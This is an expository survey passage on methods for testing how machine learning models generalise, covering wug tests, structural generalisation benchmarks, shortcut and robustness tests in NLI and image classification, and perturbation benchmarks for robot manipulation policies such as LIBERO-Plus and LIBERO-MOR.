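Evaluators can use made-up words to test structural generalisation without retraining the model. The evaluator invents words that follow the sound and spelling patterns of the language, introduces each one in a sentence and asks for a different form. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a creature and told them, "This is a wug." She then showed them two and asked them to complete "Now there are two ___." A child who answered "wugs" must have been applying a rule, since nobody had taught them that plural.

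An evaluator can also score probabilities instead of free-form answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the probability that the language model GPT-J assigns to nouns formed by adding endings such as "-ity" to made-up adjectives.

In 2023, Weissweiler and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 a wug test in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. The model never matched the best human annotator. More recent models do better, according to *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of 30 made-up nouns in Catalan, English, Greek or Spanish, with 40 people for each language.

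People's average accuracy ranged from 84.8% in English to 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also did so in English. BERT scored near zero, often answering with an unrelated word such as "tree". Excluding BERT, people and models did not differ significantly overall, though the models did better in English. The conclusion in the title is tentative because it rests on only four languages.

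The result is good evidence that these models, now more than a year old, can form regular plurals of unfamiliar words, but weaker evidence that they use a general rule. Pantelidou and colleagues made their words by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "bocket" and "rospital", so a model could copy the plural of "pocket" or "hospital". The comparison with people is also imperfect, because some human errors were typing mistakes, and the scoring rejected "sungi" as the plural of "sungus" even though the plural of "fungus" can be "fungi".

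Many tests that use made-up words also provide clues to their meaning. Berko's drawings suggested that a wug was a kind of bird, and the test in *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) defines each invented root by giving the real word it replaces. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), Wilson and Frank tried to remove such clues. They taught people and models the verb "blorked" using only active sentences of the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___". In the first experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb.

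The test included passive sentences, "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", where the two groups of nouns must swap places. People had to put a given noun in the right gap. The models had been fine-tuned on the active sentences, and they passed if they gave the correct arrangement of nouns a higher probability than the reverse.

People showed no clear difference in accuracy between active and passive sentences, but every model did worse on the passive. The models still did worse when buildings "blorked" vehicles, which suggests a meaning like that of rare verbs such as "house" and "shelter". They succeeded only when people were the subjects and drinks the objects, which suggests a meaning like that of a common verb. This is strong evidence that the models tested did not extend the verb by form alone. But the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether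 the best models of late 2026 would also fail.

Speakers also have to know where not to extend a pattern. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and experiments have found that they avoid putting even made-up adjectives of the same type before a noun. Bonial, Post and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026). The larger models could interpret made-up words in familiar constructions, but even the largest did not show this restraint with new words. A model can therefore do well on a test that rewards only extending a rule and still apply the rule too widely.

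### The second meaning of "structural generalisation"

In semantic parsing, where a model translates sentences into formulas, "structural generalisation" means interpreting sentence structures that did not occur in training. The COGS benchmark has three such cases, including deeper nesting. SLOG, which Li, Donatelli and colleagues published in 2023, extends COGS with 17 structural cases. The Transformers they tested, including pretrained ones, reached at most 40.6% accuracy, while a parser designed around sentence structure reached 70.8%. Hupkes and colleagues would call SLOG a compositional test, because the model has to produce the correct meaning.

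The same model can pass under one of the two definitions and fail under the other. Suppose its training text contains no subject with a prepositional phrase inside it, such as "the keys to the cabinet". The evaluator first tests form by checking whether the model scores "The keys to the cabinet are old" higher than "The keys to the cabinet is old". If it does, it passes. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model to write formulas for sentences, again without such subjects, and tests interpretation by asking for the formula of the correct sentence. If the formula means that the cabinet is old, the model fails.

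Published experiments have used this same gap to test both form and meaning. One filter in *Finding Structure in Language Models* removes every training sentence with a prepositional phrase in its subject, and the paper's filters generally did little harm to grammaticality judgements. The training sentences in COGS, which tests meaning, have prepositional phrases in objects but not in subjects, and the pretrained model T5 failed almost completely on the structural cases. The models and training data differ, and COGS marks formulas strictly, so the difference between form and meaning does not fully explain the contrast in results.

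Conversely, a parser might pass the test of interpretation without showing that it can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. For example, it might write the correct formula for both "the keys are old" and "the keys is old".

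## Testing robustness to spurious correlations and perturbations

"Robustness" has two meanings in machine learning. Hupkes and colleagues use it to mean not relying on shortcuts. Elsewhere, it more often means continuing to perform well on degraded or altered inputs, such as blurred photographs. A model may have only one of these properties. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them may handle blur well, because blurred grass is still green, but fail on a cow on a beach.

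### From a suspected cue to a test

To test for reliance on a shortcut, an evaluator first needs a suspect. In natural language inference, the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that occur in hypotheses with one answer more often than chance would predict. They measured this by

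PMI(word, answer) = log [p(word, answer) / (p(word) p(answer))]

which is zero if the word and the answer are unrelated. In SNLI, "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, the latter because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the premise describes. Regularities like these, which come from the way people wrote or labelled the data, are called annotation artefacts. Some may have come from the instructions. The example of an entailed sentence that workers saw was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for entailment.

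Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so to measure how well the cues alone predict the answer, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. This hypothesis-only baseline scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3% and 35.4% respectively. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets, and the baseline beat the most common answer on six. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in sentences written by language models.

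A dataset can contain spurious cues even if a baseline classifier trained without the premise scores low, because that classifier can't use cues that involve both sentences, such as shared words.

The baseline also divides a test set into easy examples, which it classifies correctly, and hard ones, which it doesn't. The best of three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy examples can create new artefacts. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them.

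### HANS

The last step is to build examples where the cue and the correct answer disagree, like the red squares and blue circles earlier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for three shortcuts based on overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the broadest of these shortcuts and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could get them right by adding a second shortcut to the first.

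For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that no model could reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They used a verb only if it occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in every construction the templates required. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

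| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis consists of… | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept | 98% | 16% |

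BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but its average over these six figures is 55%. A model that guessed would have a similar average, but it would score about 50% in every cell. The gap between the last two columns is the evidence for the shortcuts, so a report on HANS should give both columns.

The difficulty of the examples doesn't explain the gap. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, scoring about the same on examples where the shortcuts work (75%) as on those where they fail (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. HANS scores also varied between training runs across the hundred copies of BERT.

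McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six cells. For the retrained model, HANS was an in-distribution test. When they left some templates out of the added data, the improvement only partly carried over to those templates. On one withheld type of sentence with a relative clause, accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. But on passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The passives left in the added data were all non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

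### Contrast sets

HANS sentences are grammatical but sound artificial, and a model might fail partly for that reason. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from ordinary test examples, which experts edit slightly to change the correct answer. In one dataset, a model has to decide whether an argument supports a claim. The argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against "uniforms should be worn at school" but in favour of "uniforms should be banned at school". The edit reverses the answer but leaves nearly all the words and most accidental cues unchanged.

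The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every example right, including the original. The editors should not look at a model's answers while they work, or the test will be tailored to that model's mistakes. For most of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, each example took one to three minutes. These are five of their results:

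| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does the argument support the claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is the sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

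The last column isn't comparable between rows, because a set with more examples is harder to get entirely right. It is most informative when read with the other two columns. In the last row, each set has two examples. If errors on them were independent, the parser would be consistent on 0.647 × 0.460, or about 30%, of the sets. The lowest figure these accuracies allow is 64.7 + 46.0 − 100 = 10.7%. The parser's 17.3% is close to that minimum, which suggests that it usually gave the same answer before and after the edit, so it was right only once. Gardner and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser seemed to favour one word regardless of how the phrase continued.

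The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. They did about equally well on original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so BERT's drop there isn't due to harder examples. On one reading test their accuracy fell by 6.8 points, so harder examples may explain part of the models' drop on that test.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because nobody can label every possible edit. Contrast sets can also become too easy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish misogynistic comments in mixed Hindi and English from comments that quote or condemn such language. Small classifiers were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs, while a leading language model got everything right.

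### Worst-group accuracy

Shortcuts do most harm to the examples on which they fail, and an average can hide these if they are rare. Suppose a model is right on 99% of a group that makes up 95% of the data and on 40% of the rest. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.96

Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, here 40%. To test for a shortcut, the evaluator forms a group for each combination of cue and correct answer, such as red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares.

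In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to recognise toxic online comments and divided the test comments into 16 groups, by whether they were toxic and which of eight demographic identities they mentioned. Such groups matter because toxicity classifiers can learn to treat words like "gay", which are common in abusive comments, as signs of abuse in themselves. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Retraining its final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered the average to 91.0%.

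Small groups make the measure unreliable. In the first example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 examples from the smaller group, and the margin of error on its 40% score would be about 14 percentage points. Taking the minimum also biases the result downward, because the lowest-scoring group is partly lowest by chance. If a model were truly 80% accurate in each of 16 groups and the evaluator tested 50 examples from each, the lowest score would typically be around 70%. Evaluators should therefore collect extra examples from rare groups and publish every group's score and size along with the minimum.

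### Do new datasets reveal shortcuts?

Evaluators often skip these steps and test the model on another dataset for the same task, assuming that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD by their scores on each of five other datasets.

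They then ranked the same models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to where the question's words appear in the passage. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't. They measured a model's reliance as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

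| Dataset used for the scores | Agreement (τ) with the ranking by low reliance on shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

The paper also gives slightly higher figures for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78). A τ of 0.09 means that the rankings agreed on only about 55% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. Someone who chose a model by its score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA would have picked T5 Large, whose accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% where a shortcut didn't work, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA Large, which tied for the best score on SQuAD itself.

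One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the five shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. But this can't be the full explanation, since TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing reliance on shortcuts.

With ten models, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for unrelated rankings, so the small differences in the upper part of the table mean little. The contrast with the two lowest values is more convincing. The measure of reliance is imperfect because questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons. It also covers only five shortcuts in one task. Still, a good score on a new dataset is weak evidence of robustness unless someone has checked that the suspected shortcuts fail there. An evaluator can do this by applying each shortcut alone to the new dataset and measuring how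 often it gives the right answer.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these tests require somebody to think of the shortcut first. Ravuru and Srivastava partly automated this step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks a text for that pattern. A statistical test then keeps the patterns that predict an answer in two separate parts of the data.

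Such a pattern may be in the data without the trained model using it as a shortcut. To test this, the researchers have another language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, then measure whether the classifier gives a lower probability to the answer associated with the pattern. Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither model used one of the strongest patterns, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only baseline can therefore show that a shortcut is available, but researchers have to test the model itself to learn whether it uses that shortcut.

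The search rediscovered the overlap and negation cues that people had already found, which suggests that it works. But it misses any topic or writing style that a short program can't recognise. Of 100 edits checked, six had changed the correct answer, and an edit may also alter features of the text other than the pattern.

### Corrupted images at graded severity

Tests of robustness to perturbations damage ordinary inputs by known amounts. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 main kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Researchers can use the severity levels to measure whether a model fails and how quickly it does so as the damage increases.

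The usual summary is the mean corruption error, which *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses. For each kind of corruption, the evaluator averages the model's error rate over the severity levels and divides it by the error rate of a fixed baseline model. The score is the mean of these ratios. A second measure, the relative corruption error, replaces both error rates with their increase over clean images. Suppose corruption raises a model's error from 20% to 60% and the baseline's from 40% to 80%. The model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 100%, because both models' error rates rise by 40 points. Its lower corruption error comes entirely from its better accuracy on clean images.

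These scores rest on the assumption that the correct answer can still be recovered after corruption. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats common corruptions as changes that preserve the true label, but the strongest ones may not preserve it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth severity level because corruption at that level often hides the object. Testing people on the same images shows how severe a corruption must be before the correct answer starts to become unrecoverable.

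Researchers still use ImageNet-C; *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports results on it and on two later collections that add 10 and 12 corruptions. But blurred and noisy pictures are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's in LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Each distortion has five intensity levels, and the model must choose among 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "boat".

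LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections). Li and colleagues also treat models' lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that its images are new, but this evidence is weaker because they tuned the highest distortion intensities until either people or a particular model could only guess.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people on distorted images. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people beat every model on photographs broken into vertical lines when the distortion was strongest. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. Models and people tended to make mistakes on different images, and the researchers think the models probably use background pixels, among other cues. If so, a model can do well under distortion partly by relying on shortcuts.

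Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, which shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. But the higher scores are in-distribution results, like BERT's 100% on HANS, and are weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar distortions. A developer training on corrupted images can hold out some kinds of corruption for testing. *BIRD* (2025) does this with ImageNet-C, training on 15 kinds and testing on four extra ones. The gap between training and test corruptions is modest, though, since the held-out Gaussian blur resembles other kinds of blur in the training data.

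### When insensitivity is a fault

Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Deleting all the nouns from a sentence, however, often removes information a reader needs to work out the answer. If a model stays accurate after this deletion, it may be getting its answers without doing the intended task.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from inference examples and tested eight large language models and some smaller fine-tuned ones. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that remains:

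R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and chance is 33.3%, R is about 47%. For the models that answer without reasoning first, R was between 36% and 72% on MNLI. The same models looked less robust on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models and so left fewer cues. There, R was between 14% and 29%.

Memorised test questions could also explain this, so the researchers had language models write new examples based on text from after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes cue words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the examples without those cues.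 This is strong evidence that the cues matter, though most new examples had only one human annotator and the two styles also differed in sentence length. The models may still be able to reason from premise to hypothesis, since they scored 93–98% on the new examples without those cues when no words were removed.

Altered inputs can also push a model towards one answer. On inputs without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI examples, and its R was 22%. Subtracting each answer's average score to correct for this preference raised R to 49%. An evaluator who reports only raw accuracy may mistake a shift in preferred answers for lost information.

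Prior knowledge is another reason a model may not need its input. On a test of biomedical questions with supporting passages, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they already knew the answers. Such knowledge is useful if the aim is correct answers, but relying on it is a fault if the model is supposed to report what a particular document says.

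An evaluator therefore has to decide, for each change, whether the correct answer stays the same. A model that always gives the same answer would pass any test that only counts unchanged answers, so the test also needs changes that should alter the answer. Contrast sets provide these, and *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) combines deletions and added jargon with word swaps that reverse a prompt's meaning.

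## Testing learned policies one factor at a time

A policy's actions change its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to others. Scoring the policy on a fixed set of situations can miss this. For example, an evaluator might record an expert and count how often the policy chooses the expert's action in the recorded situations. The expert reached those situations by acting well, so they may not include the ones the policy reaches when it acts for itself.

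Suppose a policy matches the expert in 99% of held-out situations. The task takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and after a single error the robot never gets back on course. The probability of an error by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up for t = 1 to 100 gives the expected number of lost steps:

Σ (1 − 0.99^t) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be one step. If the first error also makes the policy fail on every later step, the expected loss is about 37 steps, and it rises to about 114 for a 200-step task. Researchers call this effect compounding error. For an error rate ε and T steps, the expected loss can approach εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T.

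Assuming that a policy never recovers from a mistake gives the worst case. A policy that drops a cup and picks it up again may lose only a few steps, yet it could have the same 99% accuracy on the expert's recordings as a policy that never recovers. An evaluator has to run the two policies to tell them apart.

Training records have a similar limitation. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of a robot policy, ABot-M0, built on different pretrained vision-language models, and ran each version 10,000 times on simulated two-armed tasks. Two versions ended training with almost the same average loss (0.00096), but one succeeded in 85.5% of rollouts and the other in 83.8%. Another pair, with losses of about 0.0011, succeeded in 80.6% and 83.8%. The study trained each version only once, so the differences may not be typical, but they show that loss is a poor substitute for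 rollouts.

### New levels from the same generator

A test that uses rollouts can still be in-distribution. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers typically train a policy on a few hundred levels and test it on others. The test levels have layouts that are new to the policy, but they come from the same generator as the training levels, so they are a held-out test set.

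If the policy scores poorly on the new levels, it has fitted its training levels too closely. A high score doesn't show how the policy would do on levels that the generator would never produce, such as ones with a new kind of obstacle, so the evaluator has to change the generator to test those.

### One change to a base task

Robotics researchers have tested many such changes, but each group chose and described them differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scheme, STAR-Gen, in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. The evaluator starts with a base task the policy has learned, such as "put carrot on plate". Each test then makes one change, called an atomic perturbation. Going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup" is not atomic, because both the object and the action change.

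A task in this scheme consists of a distribution of starting situations, an instruction and a rule for success. The type of a perturbation depends on what it changes:

- *Visual*: the distribution of the first camera image changes.
- *Semantic*: the instruction changes.
- *Behavioural*: an expert would have to move the robot differently.

These types can overlap, which gives seven categories. Gao and colleagues divide the categories into 22 finer groups, which they call axes (unrelated to the five axes of Hupkes and colleagues). Each axis contains related factors. For instance, lighting and image blur belong to the same axis.

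| Category | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | the plate has a new colour |
| Semantic | 5 | "put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | 2 | the carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | the carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | a purple cup becomes blue, and so does the cup in the instruction |
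| All three | 1 | a courgette replaces the carrot, in the scene and the instruction |

The categories describe the whole task, not the response to a single image. Moving the camera counts as purely visual because the arm must still make the same movement, even though the correct response to a given image can change.

Gao and colleagues regard the seven categories as complete for policies that turn images and instructions into actions, but concede that the 22 axes are a matter of judgement. The scheme does not measure the size of a change, so two tests of "object position" may differ greatly in difficulty. It also varies only one factor at a time, so it does not cover interactions between factors.

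### Testing the scheme on real robots

To try out the scheme, Gao and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They chose four base tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright and putting a plate in the sink. They devised 55 perturbations that covered 13 of the 22 axes.

They tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on models pretrained on images and text: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of Physical Intelligence's π0. Each model had five trials on each of the 59 conditions (4 base tasks and 55 perturbations), for a total of 885 trials.

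Most of the preparation ensured that only the intended factor changed. The publicly released OpenVLA could not put the plate in the sink, so a failure on a changed version of that task could not have been attributed to the change. The researchers therefore recorded 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task and trained the models further on these together with Bridge V2. During testing, they compared the live camera image with the demonstrations and corrected any accidental differences. They changed the sink's colour by editing the images the policy received.

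They also started two different tasks from the same arrangement of objects. If the carrot and the knife are both visible, a policy has to use the instruction to know which one to move. With only one task per arrangement, it could succeed just by recognising the scene.

The models did poorly on most axes. They generally did better on purely visual changes than on changes that required new movements, except for a new camera position. Changes to the instruction alone were also hard, even though all three models contain a pretrained language model. π0 was generally the best, and OpenVLA was noticeably worse than the others on visual changes.

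Gao and colleagues then compared versions of the models to see what improved generalisation. The table gives average success rates on one category for each comparison.

| Difference between the versions | Category | Without | With | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a larger collection of data from many robots | visual and behavioural | 22% | 48% | 0.028 |
| a language model with 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion | semantic | 18% | 35% | 0.104 |
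| extra training on questions about images | visual | 30% | 45% | 0.048 |
| a learned code for short sequences of actions | visual | 38% | 62% | 0.049 |

The evidence for the last two improvements is weak. Their p-values are just below 0.05, and with several categories to compare, one or two such results could be luck. There is better evidence that the larger data collection helped, but it did not significantly help with the changes that had been hardest for OpenVLA: new camera positions, objects of a new size or shape, and instructions that identify an object by its location.

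A second study used ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms, for longer tasks such as folding a dress. It ran 390 trials in total on three policies and measured progress through the task instead of success. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently did best. It could also follow instructions translated into another language, which the other two almost entirely failed to do. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

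### LIBERO and its seven factors

Trials on real robots are slow, and Gao and colleagues could cover only some of their axes. Most large comparisons therefore use simulation, often LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated arm does 40 household tasks. The tasks form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A standard evaluation runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts in all.

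By 2025, many policies succeeded over 95% of the time on the standard LIBERO test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that this is less impressive than it looks, because each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. The objects' starting positions differ so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. Like new levels in Procgen, the test tasks stay close to the training distribution.

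*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the same tasks by changing one of seven factors at a time. The full benchmark has 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates for π0 and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA. Both versions have a camera that views the scene from outside, and one also has a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Factor changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
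|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Sensor noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

Changing the viewpoint or starting pose lowered success rates the most. Of the ten models tested, the original OpenVLA had one of the steepest drops, from 76.5% to 1.1% with a new viewpoint. Background changes did little harm to either version of OpenVLA-OFT.

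The last two columns show how much a score depends on how the evaluator defines a factor. The viewpoint test moves only the outside camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. The 59.7% score is a fair estimate of performance when only the outside camera has moved, but not when every camera has. The wrist camera also helps explain the good results under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. When they blacked out both views, success fell to nearly zero.

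The layout factor combines two changes: adding extra objects to the scene and moving the target object. Several policies, including π0, succeeded almost as often with the extra objects, but much less often when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss, about 25 points. This could mean that the policies understood language well or that they hardly used the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the Object suite, and only the Long suite showed a significant drop. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.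 As with the deleted nouns in the previous section, tests that preserve the correct answer need to be paired with tests that change it.

### Memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been. An instruction of random letters led to nearly the same movement as the real one.

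The policy had learned to use the scene as a shortcut, which still works in the standard test. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting two tasks from the same arrangement.

LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Policies that succeeded in over 90% of standard rollouts fell to 0% under some of these changes. Success rates fell most when positions or tasks changed, while new wording and restyled objects often had little effect. When the researchers moved an object progressively farther, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding at about 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 at about 0.4. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

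They also tried combining tasks. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. This resembles a compositional test, since the policy had learned both parts separately. But the failure is more ambiguous than one on SCAN. Putting the bowl down leaves the arm in a new position, and the policy may be unable to turn on the stove from there even if it has interpreted the instruction correctly.

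### Faults along the control loop

A robot can also fail because of its own equipment. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 22 perturbations by where they enter the cycle of observation and action. Ten affect vision, four affect language and three affect proprioception (the robot's information about its own joints and gripper). Another three affect actions after the policy has chosen them, and two affect the objects in the scene.

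Each perturbation has three levels of severity. For example, an obstruction covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the camera image, and actions arrive one, three or five steps late. The researchers ran all 22 perturbations at each severity on all 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds, which makes 13,200 rollouts per policy. They also ran each task and seed once without a perturbation, from the same starting conditions, so each perturbed result has a matching baseline. These clean runs added 200 rollouts per policy, bringing the total for seven policies to 93,800.

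Clean success ranged from 79.0% to 97.0%, and success under perturbation from 39.7% to 62.7%. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA had the same standard score, succeeding in 95.0% of clean rollouts, but under perturbation GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.4% and AVA-VLA in 49.7%.

To compare policies with different clean scores, Chen and colleagues divide the perturbed success rate by the clean one:

share retained = perturbed success / clean success

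This is 60.4% for GR00T-N1.7 and 52.3% for AVA-VLA. On average, policies retained the least performance with an obstructed camera (33%) and with errors in the reported position of the gripper (39%), and the most with extra objects in the scene (78%).

Averages over policies can hide a collapse in one of them. When the instruction included an extra clause about an irrelevant task, five policies kept 60–73% of their clean success, but OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% and AVA-VLA 1.6%. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success under the other three language changes. A single score averaged over all four changes would have suggested moderate trouble with instructions in general and hidden the near-total failure on the added clause.

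The severity levels show how a policy fails as well as whether it does. OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its success with mild motion blur, 28.6% with medium blur and 2.2% with strong blur, whereas TBD-VLA retained about 68% at all three levels. When Chen and colleagues removed all proprioceptive information, three policies retained 7% or less of their success, while the other four did about as well as they had with only a few values missing. Perhaps those four make little use of this input.

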